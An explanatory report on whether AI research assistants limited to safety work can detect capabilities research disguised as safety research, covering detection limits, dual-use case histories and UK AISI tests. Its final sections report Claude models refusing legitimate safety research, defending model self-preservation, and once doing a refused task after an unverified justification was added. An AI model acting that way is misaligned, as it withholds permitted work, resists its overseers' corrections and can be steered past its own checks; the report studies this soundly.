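# Capabilities research disguised as safety research in tasks given to AI research assistants

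## What a safety-only research assistant is and why a false description could defeat it

AI safety research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make them able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. The companies that build the most advanced models do both, largely with the same tools, and they hand a growing share of both to AI systems. A safety-only research assistant is an AI system that may do safety research but not capabilities research. It is mostly a proposal so far, though Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricted frontier model development requests in 2026. This kind of limit works only if someone can tell whether a task is safety or capabilities research when it arrives, and the person asking may have reason to misdescribe it.

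The argument for the limit is about relative speed. In an essay on automating alignment research (the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the development of even more capable ones. In the other, they speed up work on handling such systems safely. Carlsmith fears that the first loop will run on fast, plentiful AI labour while the second still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce. The research group Forethought, in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, calls the ability to do AI research and development the most worrying capability, because progress could become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that work.

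An assistant that isn't limited to safety research might well speed up capabilities research more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Carlsmith similarly observes that much capabilities research comes down to whether some number went up, which a machine can check repeatedly. The essay *LLMs for Alignment Research*, written when Claude 3 was new, complained that the models of the time were useful for programming but useless for mathematical work on safety, and proposed that developers make them more useful for safety research than for capabilities research. Models have improved enormously since then, but the proposal does not depend on that earlier weakness.

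Governments might want to draw the same line for their own reasons. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict new training methods that greatly raise general capability or greatly cut the computing needed to reach it, but not research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. The rules would then have to cover AI systems too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks close monitoring of AI systems would meet fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people.

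### Two fields with one set of methods

Most safety experiments are of three kinds. Interpretability experiments investigate which components inside a model are active, what they represent and how they produce an answer. Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do under set conditions, including what it could do for a malicious user. Robustness experiments test whether a model still behaves well under attack or in situations unlike those in its training, and test ways to make it do so.

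All of these methods have uses outside safety. An engineer who learns which component causes an error can repair it and so improve the product. A developer can train a model to score higher on a test that measures a dangerous skill. Making a model robust also makes it more reliable, which customers value. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, count accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems among general capabilities, and they hold that improving these can either help or harm safety. They also consider the objection that some safety problems are impossible to study without advancing capabilities, and reply that many neglected safety problems need no such advance and that capabilities research is not neglected.

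The size of an experiment is also a poor guide to its purpose. Scher reports an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide (the H100 is a standard AI chip). Academic safety work usually involves low-compute experiments on small models, and evidently many capabilities discoveries begin the same way. Ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, so a capabilities project will probably need a bigger and more visible run, but only after the assistant has already helped with the small tasks.

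Both definitions depend on the main effect of the research, which lies in the future. Scher lists the difficulty of predicting what research will lead to as one obstacle to reviewing research plans in advance. A reviewer who cannot foresee the effect will ask about the purpose instead, and that information usually comes from the person who wants the task done.

### False descriptions, split projects and by-products

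A disguised task is one that someone falsely describes as safety research but wants for its capabilities result. It can consist of a single request.

In a split project, someone hands over the work as separate tasks, none of which shows the purpose of the whole. Each task's description may be true, so a reviewer could judge every task correctly and still misjudge the project. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes the same problem in biology, where a series of mundane questions can add up to one that a model would refuse. Honest teams also divide their work, so the division is only weak evidence of a disguised purpose.

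A capability by-product is a gain in general ability that comes from research honestly done for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such gains "capabilities externalities"; training models on human preferences is a familiar example. Nobody has lied in these cases, so even a perfect lie detector would miss the gain, which only the results can show. By-products also make disguised tasks harder to prove, because someone whose "safety" project has produced a stronger model can always say the gain was an accident.

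An outside user who disguised a task or split a project would get research help that the restriction is meant to withhold. How useful that help is depends on the alternatives, and a company that can get equally good help from an unrestricted model has little reason to lie to a restricted one.

The developer that built the assistant could usually keep a version without the limit, so a false description would help it only if a regulator, an outside auditor, its own safety staff, or the trained refusals of the model its engineers use every day held it to the limit. But the developer would also have more to gain. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) expects developers to have extremely strong incentives to use automated researchers to improve their own models, and observes that AI companies have published no detailed plans that would let outsiders check how the companies use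 these researchers. The safety label is also valuable apart from getting around the limit. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies that try to look responsible by presenting capabilities advances as safety progress, reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway. It adds that people often count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research by default, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

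### Refusal training, request classifiers and task review

Refusal training means training a model to decline certain kinds of request. Typically, a developer collects unwanted requests and harmless ones that resemble them, has people or another model judge which responses are better, and adjusts the model until it declines the unwanted requests and answers the harmless ones. The model keeps the underlying skill, which a safety-only research assistant needs because an assistant that could no longer write training code could not run a robustness experiment either. Forethought would instead restrict the skill itself by reserving the largest training runs aimed at it for an international project. Refusal training teaches the model to respond to signs that a request is legitimate, and Wybitul objects that the model infers those signs entirely from what the user supplies. Anthropic's *An off switch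 for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which concerns knowledge that can be used for good or bad ends, acknowledges that current safeguards are imperfect.

A request classifier is a separate program that sorts requests and blocks or redirects those in a restricted category. It runs alongside the model, so the developer can change it without retraining the model. It is often weaker than the model, to avoid delays, and Wybitul notes that adversaries can exploit the gap. According to Wybitul, one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, also wrongly refuses around 0.5% of queries. For AI research, the restricted category is hard to define. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is too crude in cybersecurity, where the same help can serve attack and defence. A topic such as "training small language models"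 would also be too crude a basis for refusal, since it covers a good deal of both safety and capabilities research. Scher expects that companies could easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but would find it much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything.

In task review, a person or another model checks whether a task or project matches its description. A reviewer can look at the research plan, the code, the experiment logs and eventually the results. Scher's catalogue of ways to verify research restrictions includes several forms of task review. Researchers could register their plans in advance. An AI system could screen a company's code and report only the relevant finding, such as the presence of a new training algorithm. Auditors could work full-time inside a company, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done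 at nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher thinks registration would mostly prevent accidental violations, though it would also make it harder for deliberate violators to claim that they broke the rules by accident. If the reviewer is an AI system, someone has to make sure that it is competent and that nobody can manipulate it.

### The same study, requested twice

Suppose a reviewer receives a request to study a small language model that answers questions correctly about short documents but not long ones. The assistant would place a single fact at different points in documents of increasing length, ask the model for that fact, and record where the answers go wrong. It would then compare the model's internal activity when it succeeds and when it fails, find the components that should carry the fact forward, and switch them on and off to see whether the errors change accordingly. The study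 would produce a chart of the failures and an explanation of their cause.

The requester runs a monitoring team and is clearly doing safety research. The team uses one model to check long records of another AI system's actions and flag anything dangerous. If the monitor loses the beginning of the record, it will miss a harmful plan that starts there.

A week later, a company that sells a model for answering questions about long contracts sends the same request, with the same code. It wants to know why its product fails so that it can fix the next version, which makes this capabilities research. The reviewer can easily distinguish this request from the monitoring team's if the company states its purpose, but not if it gives the monitoring team's reason instead, because the two requests are then identical.

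Closer reading will not help, because no sentence or line of code appears in one copy and not in the other. Whatever makes the decision, be it a trained refusal, a classifier or an experienced researcher, if it works from the document alone it must treat the two requests alike. A check with some randomness in it might happen to flag one and pass the other, but over many such pairs it would flag both requesters equally often. The reviewer can refuse both, and leave the monitor with its blind spot, or approve both, and improve the contract product. (If the monitoring team publishes its findings, the contract company gets them anyway. That would be a capability by-product, with no disguise anywhere.)

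### The limit on detection

Disguised tasks that exactly copy honest ones are the extreme case. Disguised tasks will usually differ slightly from honest ones in subject or emphasis, and a check can use that difference, but there is an exact limit to how much it can help.

Write H(x) for the probability that an honest task is the particular task x, and D(x) for the probability that a disguised task is x. A check gives each task x some probability φ(x), between 0 and 1, of a flag. The check's detection rate, the share of disguised tasks that it flags, is the sum of φ(x)D(x) over all possible tasks. Its false positive rate, the share of honest tasks that it flags, is the sum of φ(x)H(x). Subtracting the second from the first gives

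detection rate − false positive rate = Σ φ(x) [D(x) − H(x)].

To make the right-hand side as large as possible, the check should flag every task for which D(x) is greater than H(x), and no others. The sum then equals a quantity that statisticians call the total variation distance between H and D. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set A of tasks:

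TV(H, D) = max over A of |D(A) − H(A)| = ½ Σ |D(x) − H(x)|.

The distance is 0 when honest and disguised tasks have the same distribution, and 1 when no task could come from both groups. No check can do better than the best one, and so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV(H, D).

This is a standard result. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies it to privacy attacks and credits it to the literature on hypothesis testing. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive it from Le Cam's lemma, which states that the false positive rate plus the share of missed cases is at least one minus the distance. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to software that tries to detect AI-written student essays. None of these papers concerns research tasks, but the inequality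 holds for any two distributions.

If the distance is 0.05, roughly 95 in every 100 disguised tasks could be paired with identical honest ones. A reviewer who flags 1% of honest tasks can then catch at most 6% of disguised ones. With 10,000 honest tasks and 1,000 disguised ones, the reviewer would flag 100 honest tasks and catch at most 60 disguised ones. To catch 80% of the disguised tasks, the reviewer would have to flag at least 75% of the honest ones. These limits apply even to the best possible reviewer.

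The value 0.05 is Garland's illustration for essays. The true distance for research tasks is unknown, and it would change because people who disguise tasks have reason to make them resemble honest work. Garland's main concern is that some students write much more like a machine than others do, and that the false accusations fall on them. If a tenth of honest students write within 0.05 of the machine's output, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must wrongly accuse at least 75% of that tenth, or 7.5% of all honest students. Safety researchers who study how models train or why they fail would be in a similar position. A strict check would stop them far more often than it would stop colleagues who test chatbots for dangerous advice.

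The ceiling applies to a check that uses only the text of one task. If the check also uses a further fact z about each task, the relevant distance is the one between honest and disguised pairs (x, z), which is never smaller than the distance between the texts alone and can be far larger. The two requests for the long-input study are at distance zero as texts, but a reliable record of each requester's employer might separate them. The record must come from a source other than the requester, because a dishonest requester can write a paragraph of background in the request as easily as an honest one. Wybitul therefore proposes identity checks, institutional affiliations and official certificates, and puts the cost of the simplest checks at under two dollars a user.

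A longer record of the same requester's tasks can also raise the ceiling on detection. Chakraborty and colleagues show that when a detector judges many samples from one source together, the distance between the two possible sources rises towards 1. The number of samples needed grows as one over the square of the single-sample distance, so a distance of 0.05 requires on the order of 400 samples, and at a distance of exactly zero no number is enough. Their simplest calculation assumes that the samples are independent and either all honest or all disguised. A real research programme is less uniform than that and has fewer tasks.

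Reviewers can also check what happens to the result. Scher suggests inspecting large training runs for new methods and testing finished models for unexplained gains in capability. These checks come after the research is done, but they cover the stage where the monitoring team and the contract company finally differ, since the team repairs a monitor and the company ships a product. They matter most when the requester is the developer itself. A reviewer learns very little from knowing the developer's identity, because the same company, and sometimes the same engineer, has honest uses for both safety and capabilities research.

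## Safety research that also made AI more capable

Human feedback, interpretability, robustness and evaluation each have documented cases in which safety work, or a method that came from it, made AI systems more capable. None of these cases involved deception. The researchers published their methods and stated their aims, and some discussed the capability gain in the same paper. The cases are therefore a fair test of whether a reviewer could have predicted the gain from an honest description. If not, a false description would be unlikely to make the prediction easier.

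### Human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more of it. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for cleaning a table well. A system trained on a rough approximation may score highly without doing what its designers wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the reward from people's choices instead. The team, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, linked the problem to fears that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values, and thought that finding a way to communicate people's real objectives would do much to allay those fears.

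Their method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs three processes at once. The system acts in a simulated environment. A person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the system trains on the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

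P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A lead of 1 gives a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the person's choices as closely as possible. The person compares new clips as the system's behaviour changes, which keeps the system from exploiting old mistakes in the reward model. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

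OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text and so did not reliably follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further requests to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

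The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement learning step for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

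These preferences do not show that the small model knew as much as the large one. On its own, the training lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. But a company that can satisfy its customers with a much smaller model has cut its costs, which counts as a capability gain in this report. RLHF also spread well beyond OpenAI. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes it as part of the ordinary process that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

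A reviewer in 2017 could have predicted that this work would make AI more capable, but the size of the effect was much harder to predict. Christiano and colleagues opened their paper by noting that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where the reward was easy to specify, and that overcoming this limit could let machine learning be applied more widely. But their experiments used Atari games and simulated robots, and Paul Christiano, the lead author, later recalled that an early attempt with language models that same year did not look promising enough to scale up. Asking the researchers about their purpose would not have helped either, because they would have truthfully said it was safety.

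The size of the effect is still unsettled. Christiano defended work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay published shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that it is hard to work productively on harder alignment problems without first building the basic solution, and that many of the more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. He also thought that RLHF had added little to commercial progress so far, because training on good example answers works nearly as well, and that others would soon have developed it. He argued that holding it back might even be dangerous, since people would underestimate what AI systems could do and then catch up abruptly. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

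One critic in the discussion under the essay thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. The thread also contains the argument that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF first if others would have developed it anyway, and are responsible for the acceleration if others would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently has effects too, and that the downsides have to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the work harmful.

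The evidence on how much RLHF had made AI systems more useful was poor. OpenAI had released two similar models a few months apart, the earlier one trained on demonstrations and highly rated answers and the later one with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Others pointed out that the later model might also have had different training data. The two sides moved closer on the numbers. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2 to 5%, and put the effect of its release at one to four weeks. Both sides accepted that RLHF had made AI systems more useful, but they still disagreed about how much after seeing years of results. A reviewer in 2017 would have had to judge the question before any of those results existed.

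### Interpretability

Most large language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). Each transformer has many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a story mentions "Marta Okafor" on its first page and "Marta" again on its third, an induction head makes the model more likely to write "Okafor" next.

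Two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head gives each token information about the token before it, so "Okafor" carries information about "Marta". When the model reaches the second "Marta", the later head finds the token with that information and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The pair also works on sequences of random tokens, which the researchers used to identify such heads, so it does not rely on a stored list of names.

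Olsson and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to reverse-engineer language models to deal with safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of stronger models. They examined 34 transformers during training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability known as in-context learning. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads greatly reduced the ability. The evidence that they account for most of it in large models was only correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, gives much the same account and adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

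Nine months after the Anthropic paper, the finding contributed to a new model design. The cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length, because every token is compared with every other. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, and their cost grows almost in proportion to its length, but they were worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two small tests. In the induction head test, a model sees a special token followed by another token, and must give that second token when the special one returns. In associative recall, it sees several pairs of keys and values, and must give the value that belongs to a repeated key. The researchers trained two-layer models on 5,000 examples and measured their accuracy:

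| Model | Induction head test (%) | Associative recall (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues inferred from the failures that the older models could not reliably recall what had followed a particular token or compare tokens across a sequence. They built the H3 layer to do both. One part stores the last few tokens, another can hold a token for the rest of the sequence, and multiplications between them act as comparisons. For example, if the key "a" comes just before the value "3", the first part still holds "a" when "3" appears, and the layer stores "3". When "a" appears again, the comparison succeeds and the layer outputs "3".

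H3 also predicted ordinary language better than the older state space models did. On a standard collection of web text, it had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models and 20.6 for a transformer of similar size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A hybrid that kept only two attention layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. The team scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters, and a version with 1.3 billion generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

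Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for H3. Its speed comes from the state space layers, and the associative recall test dates from 2016. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to believe that success on such tiny tests would matter for real language, and Fu and colleagues cited them for it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an essay on H3 as a side effect of safety work, notes that the paper on a later design, Hyena, also credits the induction heads research. The essay's author doubted that either design would bring powerful AI much closer, but came to take the downsides of publishing interpretability research more seriously. In 2023 Tri Dao, one of the H3 paper's two lead authors, worked with Albert Gu to simplify H3's design into Mamba, and companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released large models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

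Someone reviewing the Anthropic project would probably have struggled to foresee this, because it proposed no new training method or model design and its immediate product was an explanation of existing models. A reviewer might have guessed that engineers would like to know how in-context learning works, but that is true of almost any important finding about how models work. One participant in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* defended publication on similar grounds, arguing that a researcher with a specific reason to expect a capability gain should perhaps hold a result back, but that interpretability gives no special grounds for general caution.

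The H3 project would have been harder to classify than the Anthropic one, at least at the start. Its first experiments trained tiny models on copying and recall and recorded which designs failed. A safety team studying which kinds of model form induction heads could run the same experiments. Fu and colleagues said they wanted to close the gap with transformers. Without that statement, the plan would not have looked like capabilities research until it reached the new layer and the language-modelling runs.

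### Robustness

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model fail. Someone can alter a photograph of a goldfinch so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image classifier no longer recognises the bird. Adversarial training is the usual defence. For each training image x with the correct label y, an attack searches for the small change ε that most increases the model's error L, and the model, whose parameters are θ, then learns from the altered image:

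minimise over θ the average of [ max over small ε of L(θ, x + ε, y) ].

Making models harder to fool also made them less accurate on unaltered images. Earlier work had reported losses of about 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and about 15% on ImageNet, the standard large collection. Some researchers argued that the trade-off was provably unavoidable.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected a more mundane cause: batch normalisation, a step in many image models that rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Altered and unaltered images have different statistics, so statistics computed over both together are wrong for each. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image but keeps separate normalisation statistics for the altered ones. After training, engineers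 discard the extra statistics, so the finished model is no larger than before.

EfficientNet-B7, then the best published model of its kind, improved from 84.5% to 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet. A larger version, EfficientNet-B8, improved from 84.8% to 85.5%, a record for models trained without extra data. It also beat a model that had more than nine times as many parameters and had been trained on an additional 3.5 billion Instagram images. The gains were greater on difficult pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models misclassify them, B7 improved from 37.7% to 44.7%.

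On ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, the small change of keeping separate statistics turned a loss of accuracy into a gain. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. The separate statistics mattered less on the largest networks. Ordinary adversarial training brought B7 to 85.1% accuracy when it used a weaker attack than earlier researchers had used, so part of the old trade-off had come from small networks and strong attacks.

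Before 2019, a well-informed reviewer would probably have rated adversarial training among the safest research to approve, because published studies had found that it made models less accurate, and a company looking for accuracy would have had little reason to request it. AdvProp, a modified version, improved accuracy, but the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) still treats lost accuracy as the usual result and AdvProp as unusual. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) confirmed the benefit on ResNet-50, where a repeat of the original method gained 0.8 points, and set out to reduce the computation needed for training. A rule that sorted methods by their known effects would have classified adversarial training correctly for years but misclassified AdvProp.

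The AdvProp plan would have been easy to classify, because its stated measure of success was accuracy on ordinary images. But honest robustness researchers also measure that accuracy, to find out how much their defence reduces it. A reviewer would need to know whether the team intended to improve accuracy or robustness, and the experiment code wouldn't show this because it records both.

### Evaluation

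An automatically graded evaluation has three parts: a set of tasks, an environment in which a model can attempt them, and a program that scores the attempts. Reinforcement learning needs the same three parts. An evaluator runs the model and averages the scores, while a developer runs it many times and uses the scores to adjust its parameters so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. The tasks and the grader can be identical in both cases, and the person who built the tasks does not need to see the separate code that adjusts the parameters.

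Researchers have long used the same task sets for both safety and capabilities research. Christiano and colleagues trained their systems on Atari games from a collection introduced in 2013 as a platform for evaluating general agents.

Software engineering offers a more recent case. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that automatically check whether a proposed fix works. OpenAI had helped prepare it partly for safety reasons, because its framework for dangerous capabilities tracked whether models could work autonomously. That December Jiayi Pan, Xingyao Wang and colleagues released SWE-Gym, which they described from the start as a training environment, with 2,438 problems of the same form from other software projects. They collected attempts by strong models, kept those that passed the tests, and trained an open model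 on them. The share of problems it solved rose by up to 19 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and a related test set.

A reviewer in 2024 could have predicted both uses, since graded problems can both test a model and train it. But this does little to help a reviewer judge a particular request. Someone who asks for 500 graded programming problems may want to find out whether a model is dangerous or to train one that programs better. Even if they honestly want the first, a colleague may later do the second. Unlike trainers, evaluators have a reason to keep some problems out of every training run, because a model that has practised on a test's own problems gets a misleadingly high score. A reviewer can ask for a commitment to do this, but would have to look at the training runs to see whether anyone kept it.

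### Whether the fields can be separated

Some safety researchers conclude from histories like these that most alignment research is dual-use, meaning that it serves both safety and capabilities. Their main argument is that the same problems hold back both fields. Current systems reason poorly about loosely defined questions and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer, which limits their ability to do alignment research and to invent new model designs and training methods. Stopping a model from cheating on its tasks likewise makes it both safer and more useful.

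They also argue that narrow improvements tend to spread. Researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers on many kinds of problem. This finding helped inspire later reasoning models, though it had looked like a harmless way to get more careful reasoning out of an existing model. If a technique makes a model better at philosophy, which alignment research needs, someone can try the same technique on engineering. On this view, a safety-only research assistant would constantly produce capability improvements as by-products, even if every user were honest.

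Others think the overlap is real but much smaller than this suggests. Training on one kind of task often transfers poorly to others, and some subjects seem to have little to do with building stronger models. One defender of separate progress gave the example that someone could greatly improve a model's command of Ainu, a language with very few speakers, without improving its reasoning. Perhaps the same is true of moral philosophy. Also, AI companies already spend enormous sums on general ability, so a safety researcher who happens to improve it adds little to what they would have achieved anyway. Discussing RLHF, Christiano similarly argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small on average.

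The four histories give some support to each side, but they are a selected sample, because people rarely write about the much larger amount of safety research that did not turn out to be useful. They show that all the main kinds of safety work can produce by-products, but not how often this happens. All four are compatible with Hendrycks and Mazeika's point that many neglected safety problems need no advance in capabilities. The average frequency of by-products also matters less to a reviewer than to a funder, since the reviewer has to decide about one project, and nothing in the descriptions of the induction heads work distinguished it from interpretability research that no engineer ever used. Some researchers have tried to separate safety research from capabilities research statistically, by measuring whether finished work raised general capability.

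A more radical position holds that capabilities research is itself good for safety. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, an essay circulating by June 2022, argues that nobody can align advanced AI without knowing what it will look like, and that capabilities research is how people find out. It cites safety teams that were studying language models, which they could not have done before those models existed. It also cites InstructGPT's confident answers to questions it knew nothing about, which gave researchers a primitive form of deception to study and companies a commercial reason to fix it. The essay also says that progress was better made then, while it was relatively slow, than later, when faster computers might allow a sudden jump.

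Several people objected in the comments. One wrote that most capabilities work doesn't try to understand how intelligence works, and compared it to testing a new engine and finding that it runs surprisingly well, which teaches an engineer much less than filling the engine with sensors. Another accepted that some alignment work has to wait for more advanced systems, but denied that hurrying towards them gains any time. If capabilities research is the only thing holding back advanced AI, then speeding it up is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for a few years. The argument for hurrying succeeds only if something else, such as the supply of computing power, determines when advanced AI arrives. A third commenter reduced the disagreement to a choice between ten years of work with the relevant kind of AI available only for the last two, and six years with it available throughout.

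More recent versions of the argument concern AI research assistants. An assistant that writes persuasive but mistaken safety research could lead a company to trust a safeguard that does not work, so proponents argue that making assistants more reliable is worth some acceleration of capabilities. One participant in a debate about this imagined gaining three days of progress on abilities useful for safety for each day of progress on dangerous ones. Another put the ratio at one to one, arguing that a reliable understanding of complicated subjects is what AI systems still need to become dangerous.

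This disagreement makes tasks hard to review even when researchers are honest. A researcher who accepts the argument can sincerely describe work on a model's general reasoning as safety research, even though it would also make AI more capable. Investigating the researcher's motives would only confirm this description. A restriction based on purpose would therefore have to allow the work, while one based on main effect would exclude it only if the reviewer could foresee that effect, which nobody did for RLHF.

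## Refusals that follow the stated purpose: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The cheapest check on a safety-only research assistant would be its own judgement, because it already reads every task in full and a developer can train it to decline capabilities research without hiring reviewers. Whether the assistant would catch a disguised task depends on whether it bases its refusals on the work itself or on the reason given for it. The closest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In late 2025, its researchers found that some Claude models often refused to help with safety research.

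### A simulated AI lab

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no case of sabotage, and the refusals were a side result. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The paper appeared in April 2026, but AISI had examined the early Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model. AISI published the first results later that month in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

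The research was simulated. A second model played the human colleague and generated all tool output, while the model under test was given a setting resembling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running inside Anthropic. Each scenario combined four choices. The research motivation was the behaviour that the fictional researchers wanted to monitor, change or improve. The research activity was their method, such as writing artificial training data, summarising experiments on several versions of a model, or choosing a monitor to flag worrying traffic. The other two choices were whether to include a replacement threat, which made the assistant itself the subject of the research, and whether to include autonomy, which meant that the assistant worked alone instead of helping a user.

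The motivations fell into two groups. The safety-relevant ones included making a model less inclined to preserve itself, making it less likely to report wrongdoing that hadn't happened, and changing its views on particular issues. The general ones included better mathematics, better software tests and fewer errors in using tools. This second group is effectively capabilities research, since a model that improves at mathematics can do more. So the study gave the same assistants both safety research and capabilities research, with the same methods, although it wasn't designed to compare the two.

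### The wrong research refused

The early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the safety-relevant tasks far more often than the general ones. Opus 4.1 refused much less than either, and GPT-5 hardly refused at all. Making the assistant the subject of the research did not change the overall refusal rate in either group. The early Opus 4.5 refused less when it could reason before answering. In its reasoning, it sometimes leaned towards refusal at first, then concluded that it was overthinking the wider implications. Reasoning had no significant effect on Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues concluded that the motivation, rather than the other factors, generally drove the refusals.

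A safety-only research assistant would need the opposite pattern of refusals. Nobody had told these models to avoid capabilities research, so their willingness to improve another model's mathematics was not a failure. But their refusals clearly depended on something other than whether the work would improve capabilities. In explaining them, the models often objected to the research's aim, writing that a model's self-preservation was valid in some circumstances, or that models should be free to report wrongdoing when they thought it appropriate. When the research concerned their own training, they sometimes said that people should approve and oversee it and that an AI system should not carry it out. They also called some tasks too broad, and offered recommendations while declining to change training data or working products themselves.

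Some of these objections are reasonable. An engineer might also hesitate to make a model less willing to report fraud, or ask who had approved the change. But none of the objections is about whether the research would make AI more capable.

The rates also exaggerate how often honest researchers ran into refusals. AISI picked the safety-relevant motivations because similar subjects had produced unusual behaviour in early trials, so they are not a fair sample of safety research. Anthropic also reported that the released Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less than the version AISI had tested. But Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the simulation, when an AISI researcher asked it to help format text that described the study's scenarios. It said that it did not want to assist research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities.

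### The work or the wording

The finding that motivation drives refusals is ambiguous, because changing the motivation also changed the work. Training data written to reduce self-preservation has to differ from training data written to improve mathematics. The main experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the motivation on refusals from the effect of the work. Separating them requires keeping the task the same and changing only the words around it.

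This happened once at AISI by chance. A researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to edit transcripts automatically so that the models under test would report that they were in ordinary use. It refused, saying this would trick models about their situation and damage the integrity of evaluations. After the researcher added a file explaining why the research was important, Sonnet 4.5 did the work, although the edits were the same and it could not check the explanation. The early Opus 4.5 refused even with the same file, so models differ. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that an unverified account of the purpose can reverse a refusal.

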